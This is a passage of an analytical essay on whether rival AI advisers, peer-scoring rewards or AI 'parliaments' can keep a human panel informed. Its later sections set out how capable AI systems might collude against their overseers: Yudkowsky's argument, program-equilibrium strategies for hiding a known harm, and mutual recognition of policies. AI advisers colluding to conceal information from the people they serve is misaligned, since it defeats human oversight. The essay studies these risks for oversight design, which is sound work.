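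Information is a substitute when each side's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's, as with two noisy measurements of the same thing. The second result allows for a user who makes mistakes, which add two further losses: she misestimates the value of each action, and she sometimes picks a worse one. Longer conversations reduce the estimation errors, but with four actions and perfect market alignment, the worst-case formula requires more than 10²⁵ rounds to keep the total loss below a quarter of the utility scale. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

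The benefit of hearing from advisers with opposed aims comes from their responses to one another. In another of the paper's examples, a judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. Her utility is the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information will convict. The defence lawyer identifies every innocent defendant but passes off half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3 points instead of the maximum of 2. A prosecutor who takes the defence into account gains by exposing the guilty defendants who would otherwise go free.

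### Testing whether the weights exist

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The user was GPT-4.1 mini prompted to judge like an everyday person, and the advisers were the same model given 100 rewordings of that prompt. The best non-negative weighting of the advisers had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the user's utility was the average rating by real viewers, and the reduction was about 75%. The best weightings used only about 18 advisers for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens.

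A simple average of all the advisers did worse than the best single adviser on MovieLens. This suggests that their errors tended to be in the same direction instead of cancelling out as random errors would.

A third test used OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls. The users were individual respondents, 50 from each survey, and the advisers were nine language models. The best non-negative weighting of the models consistently fitted a person's answers better than any single model did, and the fit generally improved with more models.

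All three tests measure error averaged over many cases, but the theorems assume a limit on the error in every case. A weighting could match the user closely on 999 scenarios and still be far off on the one with the highest stakes. The advisers also weren't competing, so the tests are evidence about the condition, not about the effects of competition.

### Whether advisers would reach an equilibrium

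To study competition itself, Collina and colleagues simulated a simple version of the game in which the user picks one adviser. The simulation had up to six advisers, a handful of states and actions, and one round of conversation. The advisers took turns changing their rules until none could gain by changing again. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. Even in that equilibrium, she always got at least what the theorem guarantees, though sometimes no more. In most cases, adding a second adviser significantly improved the user's outcome.

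Larger games may be much harder to solve. Hossain and colleagues (2024) proved, according to Yachbes and Tardos, that when several advisers send independent signals, even finding one adviser's best response is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that real advisers will fail to reach an equilibrium. But they are a reason to ask for evidence of an equilibrium in each case instead of assuming one.

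A live forum also fits the model poorly because Collina and colleagues assume that advisers commit to their rules before the conversation starts. They acknowledge that this assumption may become less realistic as AI agents come to remember and adapt. They also assume that the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears.

### Several users with different aims

A panel's members may want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users, each of whom chooses one provider and takes her own action. Its main condition, weak market alignment, requires that each provider's utility split into a separate component for each user, and that each user's utility be close to a non-negative combination of the providers' components for her.

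If providers can tailor their models to each user, in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. However, that adviser has only the information that all the relevant providers share. If only H had the hospital records on the diesel plants, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that anyone learned what was in them.

If each provider has to offer the same model to everyone, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 learns the truth and acts on it, and 2/3 if user 2 learns nothing and does nothing. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. Because any message reaches both users, a provider gets 1/3 if it reveals the truth and 2/3 if both users stay ignorant, so both providers say nothing useful. If they could tailor their models to each user, provider 1 would inform user 1 and provider 2 would inform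 user 2.

A panel that hears all its advisers in open session is closer to the second case. Private briefings might therefore draw out more information, but they would make it harder for rival advisers to correct each other.

Collina and colleagues recover a guarantee for shared models under strong market alignment, where each provider's utility is close to a non-negative combination of the users' utilities. Their remaining assumptions can be met if, for example, providers are able to reveal everything they know. In a test with demographic groups from OpinionQA as the users, errors were roughly 40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one. The guarantee is also fragile when new users join. In one example, the original user's utility drops from 1 to 2/3 when the market gains a user whom the provider would rather keep uninformed. With tailored models, newcomers don't affect the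 guarantee for existing users.

### When every adviser prefers the harmful plan

In the power shortage, market alignment holds exactly if plan D isn't available. Weights of 1/3 on H, I and G reproduce the panel's utility for every other outcome. H favours closing factories and I favours cutting power to homes, but these biases cancel out.

Now add plan D, and suppose the plants are harmful. Each system values D at 8 and B at 6, so every non-negative weighting scores D at least as high as B. The panel values B 4 points above D. Adding a constant changes both scores by the same amount, so the weighted sum must differ from the panel's value by at least 2 points for one of the plans. If the weights add up to 1, as the definition requires, the error is at least 3 points.

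An error that large makes the guarantee useless. If the panel thinks harm is as likely as not, it would get 7 on average with a perfectly aligned adviser. The theorem guarantees only 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, which is less than the panel gets from any outcome in the table.

All three systems prefer D, so they have the same reason not to mention the harm as they had in a debate. Adding more advisers that prefer D wouldn't reveal it, but adding one that represented the neighbouring town would.

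Following Milgrom and Roberts's argument, the panel could refuse D unless someone proves that the plants are harmless. If they are harmless, all three systems have an incentive to supply the proof, because it raises their utility from 6 to 8. If no proof arrives, the panel can conclude that the plants are probably harmful and choose B. This rule would let the panel do as well as if it had known the truth, even though all its advisers share the same bias.

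But the panel has to know that a proof would exist if the plants were harmless. Suppose the panel initially puts the chance of harm at 10%, and the systems could prove harmlessness only half the time when the plants are harmless. Silence then raises the chance of harm to about 18%. The panel would still choose D, which is the better plan until that chance passes one third. If the systems could prove it 90% of the time, silence would raise the chance of harm to about 53%, and the panel would choose B. A strict rule against unproven plans avoids this calculation but sometimes rejects a harmless plan. The panel must also have thought of the harm in the first place, or it won't know what proof to ask for.

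### Rewarding advisers for checking one another

A designer who controls the systems' rewards can try to change what the systems gain by staying silent. Bergemann and colleagues analyse two ways to do this, peer scoring and coupled rewards.

Peer scoring relies on one agent's information being a clue to another's. In one example, the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two agents each receive a high or low signal. Both signals are high in state 1, while in state 0 one agent, chosen at random, gets a low signal. The human wants both agents to choose action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but the agents always prefer action 1.

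An agent with a high signal thinks the other agent's signal is high with probability 2/3, while an agent with a low signal is certain the other's is high. The designer scores each report by how well the beliefs it implies predict the other agent's report. An agent with a high signal expects a score of 5/9 if it reports truthfully and 1/3 if it lies. An agent with a low signal expects 1 if it reports truthfully and 7/9 if it lies. Lying lowers the expected score by 2/9 in both cases, and the designer can multiply the scores until this loss outweighs anything an agent could gain by lying. The scheme also cancels the agents' preference for action 1 and punishes disobedience without limit.

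To set the scores, the designer must know what every possible type of agent would believe about the others and how it would value each outcome, but not which types are present. Even this is a lot to know about an AI system whose objective is in doubt.

The proof shows that an agent can't gain by lying and disobeying at the same time, but it doesn't rule out gains from two agents lying together. In the example, if both agents always report "high", each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest, and the human's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. Each agent would have an incentive to break the agreement, though, because it would score 1 by reporting "low" while the other reported "high".

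Under coupled rewards, each agent's reward depends on the difference between the two agents' actions. The human wants both agents to match a number that only the agents can see, but each agent prefers to miss it by an amount called its bias. Suppose the biases are 2 and −2. Without coupled rewards, each agent misses by 2, and the human's loss, the sum of the squared errors, is 8. The designer doesn't know the biases but knows how they are related, here that they are equal and opposite. The difference between the actions therefore reveals both biases, and the rewards use it to offset them. One version of the scheme reduces each miss to 0.2 and the loss to 0.08, and the designer can make the loss as small as desired.

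Here too, the proof covers only one agent departing at a time. If the agents moved both actions by the same amount, their rewards wouldn't change. But because their biases are opposed, the move would help one and hurt the other, so they would need a way to share the gains for both to benefit. Bergemann and colleagues say the scheme cannot achieve the best outcome if the biases can vary independently. The scheme also requires opposing biases, whereas H, I and G all lean towards the diesel plants.

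## The case for a parliament of delegates that bargain and vote

Debate and competition between advisers both aim to find the right choice for a panel, but there may be no right choice if the panel's members weigh health against industry differently. A judge who declared one side the winner would only add another opinion. Advocates of a parliament therefore argue for a fair compromise, reached by delegates who bargain and vote on behalf of the conflicting values, much as politicians do for their voters.

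The idea of a parliament of values comes from philosophers who were trying to work out what people should do when they are unsure which set of values is correct. Few people are certain, but someone who is will see no merit in compromising with values they think are wrong.

### The moral parliament

Suppose a person assigns each of several moral theories a probability of being true, called a credence. The simplest rule is to follow the most likely theory. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, show how this rule can fail. Someone may be 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and 10% sure that egoism is. If the 90% is split equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets only 9%. Egoism is then the most likely single theory, so a person following the rule would act selfishly.

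Another rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, scores each option under each theory and averages the scores, weighted by credence. This requires putting the theories on a common scale, which they don't provide. It also allows a theory with a tiny credence to dominate every decision if its scores are large enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. For example, if a theory holds that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, someone who is almost sure the theory is false could still have to organise their life around not killing insects.

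In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Even a small group of delegates can win on the issues that matter most to them by giving way on others. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness, would live selfishly but might give part of their income to research on existential risks. He called the model a metaphor and said it left some things undetermined.

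Newberry and Ord fill in some of the missing rules. They prefer proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Any vote might decide the outcome, so a majority can't ignore a minority, and every delegate has a reason to look for a compromise that others would also vote for.

Suppose plan D isn't available in the power shortage, and H, I and G have one vote each. Without a deal, each votes for its favourite, so plans A, B and C each have a one in three chance. That lottery is worth about 5.3 on average to every delegate. Plan B is worth 6 to each of them, so they all do better by agreeing to vote for B. If H had half the votes and the others a quarter each, the lottery would be worth 6.25 to H, which is more than plan B, so H could hold out for better terms.

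The lottery may pick an option that hardly anyone wants. Bostrom avoids this with a trick that Newberry and Ord also use. The delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, because they believe it does, but the option with the most votes always wins. This works for imaginary delegates, because the philosopher can stipulate what they believe. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would see through the trick. AI delegates might too, since published papers describe it and language models learn from such text. A delegate that saw through it and held 51% of the votes would have no reason to bargain.

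### Trading across issues

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example of how much delegates can gain by trading. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but the use of the money matters far more. Under common-sense morality, supporting the homeless is slightly better, but not killing matters far more.

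| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the parliament takes up the two choices separately, the delegates are evenly matched on each, and the bargaining solution is to toss a coin. Two coin tosses are worth 0 on average under both theories. If the parliament takes up the choices together, each delegate can give way on the choice that matters less to it, and they settle on an outcome worth 9 under both theories.

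A parliament can find better trades if it decides more issues at once, but it would never finish if it tried to settle every future decision together. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to choose how many issues to group. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a serious fault that the result depends on the grouping, because every grouping is arbitrary except one that includes all decisions. In a forum, whoever chooses the issues for a session therefore controls which trades are possible.

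### The Nash bargaining solution

The standard prediction of what bargainers will agree on comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. Let uᵢ be the utility of an outcome to delegate i, and dᵢ the utility of the fallback outcome, which takes effect if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

among the outcomes that leave no delegate worse off than the fallback.

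Nash's theorem covers two parties. It assumes that the set of utilities they can reach is closed, bounded and convex (the last because they can agree on lotteries between outcomes), and that some outcome is better than the fallback for both. His solution is then the only one that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** No available outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
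- **Symmetry.** If swapping the two parties would leave the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
- **Independence of scale.** Multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which outcome is the solution.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some outcomes become unavailable but the solution and the fallback remain, the solution stays the same.

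To prove this, we first rescale the utilities so that the fallback is worth 0 to both parties and the outcome with the largest product is worth 1 to both. We can do this because scale doesn't matter. No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. We then add imaginary outcomes until the problem is symmetric, keeping every sum at 2 or less. Symmetry and efficiency make (1, 1) the solution of this larger problem. Removing the imaginary outcomes doesn't change the solution, because they are irrelevant alternatives.

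The same formula applies to three or more parties if a deal needs everyone's consent. In the power shortage, the fallback is worth 2 to each delegate.

| Plan | Gains of H, I and G over the fallback | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A: shut factories | 7, −1, 3 | Ruled out: I falls below 2 |
| B: share the cuts | 4, 4, 4 | 64 |
| C: cut homes at night | −1, 7, 3 | Ruled out: H falls below 2 |
| D: run the diesel plants | 6, 6, 6 | 216 |

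The parliament chooses plan D unanimously. As with the rival advisers, no weighting of the three delegates would favour B. A different decision rule wouldn't help either, because D beats each of the other plans in a majority vote, and under proportional chances all three delegates would do better by agreeing on D than by accepting the lottery. If the plants are harmful, the panel gets 2 from this agreement, the same as if the talks had failed. The agreement meets all of Nash's conditions, but those conditions concern only the parties to the bargain, so the result depends on who has a seat.

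The bargain also depends heavily on the fallback, which is what each delegate gets if talks break down. Suppose two delegates divide 100 megawatts, each values every megawatt equally, and they choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If a breakdown leaves both with nothing, they maximise x(100 − x), where x is the first delegate's share, and each gets 50. If a breakdown leaves the first delegate with 40 megawatts and the second with nothing, they maximise (x − 40)(100 − x), and the first gets 70 while the second gets 30. The product is then 30 × 30 = 900, compared with 10 × 50 = 500 for an even split. Each delegate gets its fallback plus half of the remaining 60 megawatts.

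Whether the 70-to-30 split is fair depends on why the hospital delegate's fallback is 40 megawatts. If the law guarantees hospitals that amount, the split reflects a right that people chose to protect. If the delegate merely controls the switch, it gets a larger share because of its power over the others. A delegate can therefore gain by improving its own fallback, or worsening its rival's, before the talks begin. The calculation also assumes that the delegates know each other's utilities, make no threats and keep their agreements.

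### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's solution to moral theories. They use each theory's credence, pᵢ, as an exponent on its gain:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

This solves the problem of the ten versions of utilitarianism, because if they all rank the options in the same way, ten exponents of 0.09 have the same effect as one exponent of 0.9. In the 100-megawatt example, a delegate with a weight of 0.7 and no fallback gets 70 megawatts, the same amount a delegate with a fallback of 40 megawatts gets when the delegates have equal weights.

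The formula favours options that are good under every theory. Suppose one option scores 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, another scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.7 under both. If the fallback scores 0 under both, the compromise wins for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7.

When the theories are all in one person's head, it isn't clear what the fallback should be, because nothing literally happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including giving each theory the worst utility it could get from any available option, holding a lottery that picks each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory, and doing nothing. The choice of fallback can change the verdict. A forum avoids this puzzle because something does happen if the delegates fail to agree, but whoever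 sets that fallback has great influence over the outcome.

The fallback can even bring back fanaticism. Suppose the majority's theory has 99% credence and the minority's has 1%. The majority would lose 1 point by giving in and a further 100 points if bargaining broke down. For the minority, a breakdown is no worse than losing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula then gives the minority everything it wants. At these credences, this happens whenever the majority's further loss from a breakdown is more than 99 times its loss from giving in. In the same way, a small faction in a forum could dictate terms to everyone else if a breakdown were no worse for it than losing.

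In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which first rescales the theories so that their scores have equal spread. Besides the grouping of decisions, they object to how Nash's solution treats split donations. Someone torn between a charity for the poor and one for animals may want to give some money to each. Nash's solution can recommend a split, but it ranks the split equal to tossing a weighted coin to decide which charity gets all the money, and people who want to split generally don't think the coin is as good. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

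Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a variant that gives theories shares of the person's resources instead of votes. This suggests a natural fallback of letting each theory's delegate spend its own share. This fallback is better suited to decisions about money or megawatts than to deciding whether to run a particular plant.

### Cycles and the order of votes

Voting can produce a result when bargaining doesn't, but the result may depend on the procedure. Suppose three delegates rank districts X, Y and Z by which should get its power back first.

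| Delegate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This cycle in majority preferences is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the chair puts X against Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If the chair starts with Y against Z, the final winner is X, and if the chair starts with Z against X, it is Y. The chair can therefore make any district win by leaving it out of the first vote.

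Delegate 1 may foresee this and vote against its first choice. When X faces Y first, delegate 1's honest vote for X leads to a win for Z, its last choice. If it votes for Y instead, Y wins both rounds, and delegate 1 gets its second choice. The chair can still decide the outcome when all three delegates think ahead, because each order of votes still leads to a different winner. It only has to pick a different order than it would if they voted honestly.

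Newberry and Ord regard such cycles as a major theoretical defect of the moral parliament. A person who follows its votes through a series of separate decisions can end up with a result that every theory ranks below another available one.

### The theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that these problems aren't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns a finite group of at least two voters and at least three options. Each voter ranks the options, possibly with ties. A rule turns every possible combination of such rankings into a single group ranking, which must cover all the options and contain no cycles. In its standard form, the theorem supposes that the rule also meets two conditions:

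- If every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Then one voter is a dictator, meaning that whenever this voter strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking also places that option higher, whatever the other voters want.

The second condition is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, it differs from Nash's condition of the same name. Nash's condition applies when the available options change, while Arrow's applies when voters change how they rank the other options.

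Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, in papers of 1973 and 1975, proved a related result about honesty. Suppose a rule picks a single winner, without using chance, for every possible combination of strict rankings by a finite group of voters, and at least three options can win. If no voter can ever get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always the option that one particular voter ranks highest among those that can win.

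Newberry and Ord note that someone who imagines a moral parliament can avoid this problem by stipulation, as with the trick about votes and chances. The designer of an AI forum can't stipulate that the delegates are honest. But the theorem shows only that every rule of this kind, except a dictatorship, sometimes rewards a false ranking, not that this happens often or that a delegate will know when it does.

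### What it costs to avoid these results

Both theorems have assumptions that a designer can drop, for example by allowing chance. If the parliament draws one delegate's ballot at random and adopts its first choice, no delegate can gain by misreporting its ranking. In the cycle, each district would then have one chance in three. But a delegate with 1 seat in 100 would decide one case in 100 on average, and over 100 decisions it would have a 63% chance of getting its way at least once. That risk may be too high if its favourite option does permanent harm. And if delegates bargain before the draw, as Newberry and Ord want them to, they can gain by bluffing about which deals they would accept.

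Another way out is available when the delegates' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each delegate has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of delegates, the middle delegate's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote, and a rule that selects it gives no delegate a reason to lie. In the power shortage, plans A, B and C form a line from protecting homes to protecting factories. H prefers A, G prefers B and I prefers C, so B wins.

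The designer can't make preferences fit a line, though. On a line, the middle option is never anyone's last choice, but each district in the cycle is some delegate's last choice. Similarly, once plan D is added to the power shortage, no ordering of the four plans fits the preferences of both H and I. To get a line, the designer would have to leave out some of the options or delegates.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the voting rule uses only rankings. A designer can drop this assumption by asking delegates how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose the three delegates score the districts from 0 to 10.

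| Delegate | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 15 |

The cycle disappears and Y wins. But delegate 3 ranks Y last, so it benefits from raising its score for X from 5 to 10, which makes X win with 20 points. Scoring therefore gives delegates a reason to exaggerate, and adding up the scores assumes that one delegate's points are worth the same as another's.

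Trading across issues avoids that comparison, because a delegate shows how much an issue matters to it by what it gives up on other issues. This works only if the parliament considers several issues together and the delegates care about them to different degrees.

### When the delegates are AI systems

In the philosophers' version, someone imagines what the delegates would agree on. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, propose a version in which AI models act as the delegates. They use three moral theories as examples: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism, and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Each delegate consists of three models, which handle a question as follows:

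1. The delegate's generator writes an answer that fits its theory.
2. Each answer passes round the other delegates, whose modifiers rewrite it to suit their own theories while keeping it acceptable to the rest.
3. Each delegate's evaluator scores every finished answer from 0 to 1.
4. The answer with the highest total score wins, with each theory's scores weighted by its credence.

In training, a modifier would get a bonus when its version had the highest total, but only if that version also scored well enough under the modifier's own theory. This condition is meant to stop the modifier from simply pleasing the others.

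Ouwerx and colleagues write that the delegates vote believing that votes determine an option's chance of winning, but their design makes the final choice by a weighted sum of scores. Newberry and Ord describe that kind of rule, with no bargaining or strategic voting, as the parliamentary equivalent of maximising expected choiceworthiness, so the design also needs a common scale. Compromise comes only from the modifiers' rewriting, which makes the modifiers the most important part of the design, but the researchers didn't test them.

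They tested only the evaluators, using the chatbots Claude, Bard and ChatGPT. Each saw 40 moral questions and answers that people had scored under the three theories, and then scored 20 more. The sum of squared differences from the human scores was between 2.98 and 3.78. When the chatbots saw no examples and gave a single score for all three theories, the sum was between 4.60 and 12.23. The first method reduced the sum by an average of 57.3%.

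This comparison is weak evidence for the parliament, because the baseline couldn't have done well. For example, people scored an answer that permits lying to prevent harm at 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. The best single score for all three theories is 0.43, which leaves a total squared error of 0.53. The baseline also lacked the 40 examples, so the test can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of scoring each theory separately. Even with the examples, the typical error was between 0.22 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily change which of two similar answers wins.

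The simulated Flemish coalition talks came closer to a working parliament, although a broker wrote the agreement for the delegates.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, want a parliament for a different reason. They worry that a capable AI system might change its values in response to a philosophical argument, such as the argument that our moral beliefs are unjustified because natural selection shaped them regardless of their truth. A single powerful system that accepted such an argument could do great damage. They would therefore give power to a group of AI systems with different outlooks and require a high level of agreement before the group could act. An argument that swayed one member would probably not sway others, and the group would do nothing until people had replaced or corrected the member at fault.

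Dale and Saad illustrate this with a proposed test, for which they report no results. It would use three copies of GPT-4, tuned to reason as, for example, a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The copies would read invented evidence that evolution produced the belief that early death is bad through a process unconnected to moral truth. They would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical.

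The protection depends on how independent the members are. If an argument has a 10% chance of swaying each of three members independently, the chance that it sways all three is 0.1%. If any argument that sways one member also sways the others, the chance is still 10%. Three copies of the same model may be closer to the second case.

Requiring agreement also protects people only if doing nothing is safe, which it isn't in the power shortage. And a consensus rule doesn't stop a harmful plan that every member favours, such as plan D.

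## The argument that capable systems would settle matters among themselves

Debate, competition and bargaining all depend on the delegates remaining rivals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that sufficiently capable systems would instead make a deal with one another and leave people out of it. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can prevent such deals, and the two have argued about it directly.

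### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, Yudkowsky imagines twenty systems with different goals, all far more capable than any person. His argument has three premises:

1. The systems have something to gain by cooperating, unless their utilities are exact opposites.
2. They can predict one another well enough for each to cooperate on condition that the others do.
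3. People can't predict the systems that well, so they can't take part in the deal.

If all three hold, playing the systems against each other stops working once they are capable enough. Suppose one system designs a machine and another checks the design for dangers. The designer could commit to sharing its gains with any checker that approves. The checker wouldn't need to know what the designer wants, only that it would keep its word. People couldn't make a competing offer on the same terms, because they couldn't tell whether either system would honour it. Yudkowsky says that if people did understand the systems that well, they wouldn't need rivals, because they could build one system that they knew would cooperate with them.

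Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but he doubts they could do enough to protect people from the stronger ones that would soon follow.

### Why different goals leave something to share

If plans A and C were the only possible outcomes of the power shortage, systems H and I would be in a zero-sum game. H gets 9 from A and 1 from C, and system I gets the reverse, so neither has anything to offer the other. But the talks can also fail, which is worth only 2 to each. That one additional outcome gives them a common interest, because both would rather toss a coin between A and C, which is worth 5 to each on average, than let the talks fail.

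Two systems that want the same resources could still share an interest in not being switched off. Each would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the resources to the certainty of getting none, even if they agreed on nothing else.

One objection is that such systems would eventually fight, so any alliance between them would be temporary. That may be true, but an alliance could still last long enough to shut people out. The objection is stronger against the third premise, since a system that needs a temporary ally might choose people.

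A designer who wants the debaters' utilities to be exact opposites can easily write a game in which one gains what the other loses, but the game fixes only their rewards. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can control a trained system's objective precisely enough to make it the exact opposite of another's. If he is right, any stake the debaters share besides the verdict gives them something to trade. The first premise is therefore hard to deny, but the gains may be small. Two debaters that care almost entirely about winning might have too little in common for a deal to be worthwhile.

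### How programs can cooperate conditionally

Suppose the diesel plants are harmful, and H and I can each prove it. The panel promises that if only one system proves it, it will choose that system's favourite among the remaining plans. If both do, it will toss a coin to choose between A and C. The table gives H's utility first.

| | I stays silent | I reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| H stays silent | Plan D: 8, 8 | Plan C: 1, 9 |
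| H reveals the harm | Plan A: 9, 1 | Coin toss: 5, 5 |

Each system does better by revealing the harm, whatever the other does. The panel then gets 5 instead of the 2 it would get from plan D. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both systems would prefer mutual silence to mutual revelation.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how that reason can disappear when each player submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. Suppose H and I both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, stay silent. Otherwise, reveal the harm." The programs match, so both stay silent and get 8. If H submitted anything else, I's program would reveal the harm, and H would get at most 5. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so the panel's offer no longer tempts either of them.

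Tennenholtz also proved that many other outcomes can be stable in this way, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold it down, which is 5 in this example. For example, H could stay silent every time while I revealed the harm 40% of the time, which would be worth 5.2 to H and 8.4 to I. Mutual revelation is an equilibrium too, since no player gains by staying silent against a program that always reveals the harm. So the theorem shows that collusion can be stable, but not that systems would settle on it. Yudkowsky's claim that cooperation among the systems is the natural equilibrium needs a separate argument for why they would choose it over the others.

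Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a difference of a single character prevents cooperation. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls this solution fragile and proposes a program that cooperates unconditionally a small fraction of the time. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. The unconditional cooperation keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever. If that fraction is 5%, a system that always reveals the harm averages 5.2 against this program, still well below 8. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

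*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) takes another approach, using programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If we can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then we can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists. The programs don't need to be identical, and they never cooperate with a program that defects.

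### How well the systems must know each other

Real systems would know much less about each other than these programs do. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study what happens when each program receives only a belief about which program it faces. A designer controls how informative that belief is. If it reveals nothing, the game becomes the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation isn't an equilibrium. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful strategies spread through a population.

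In the power shortage, we can calculate how well the systems must know each other's policies for silence to be the better choice. Suppose each system stays silent only if it believes the other has the same policy, and it recognises the other's policy correctly with probability q. Two such systems average 3q² + 5 points each, while a system that always reveals the harm averages 9 − 4q against one of them. Conditional silence is therefore the better policy once q exceeds two thirds, which is far from perfect recognition. If the panel gave a lone informer a bonus worth 3 more points, the threshold would rise only to 70%. But the calculation assumes that a system can't fake its policy, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

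The evidence on whether systems can understand one another's code is mixed. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* reports that in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, code analysis was so fragile that the top finishers did not use it. Language models do better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

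People wrote these strategies as short programs, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers produced by training. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects early advanced systems to be so messy that they could understand each other only by watching behaviour, much as people would. He therefore doubts that reading code will matter for early cooperation between AI systems.

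This objection also affects the third premise. Systems could avoid this problem by submitting simple programs to act for them, but people could read those programs too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner count this as an advantage of having agents act through code, since regulators could inspect it. Yudkowsky's deal, however, depends on commitments that only the systems can verify.

### Whether people would be left out

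*A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on reading code. In its thought experiment, two rival colonial powers have just reached a pre-industrial tribe, which offers to help one of them trap the other. The offer is a good one, but the powers meet with each other far more often than with the tribe. They learn of the scheme, trade concessions on larger matters and make each other better offers than the tribe could. They then divide the territory, though each hates the other more than it hates the tribe.

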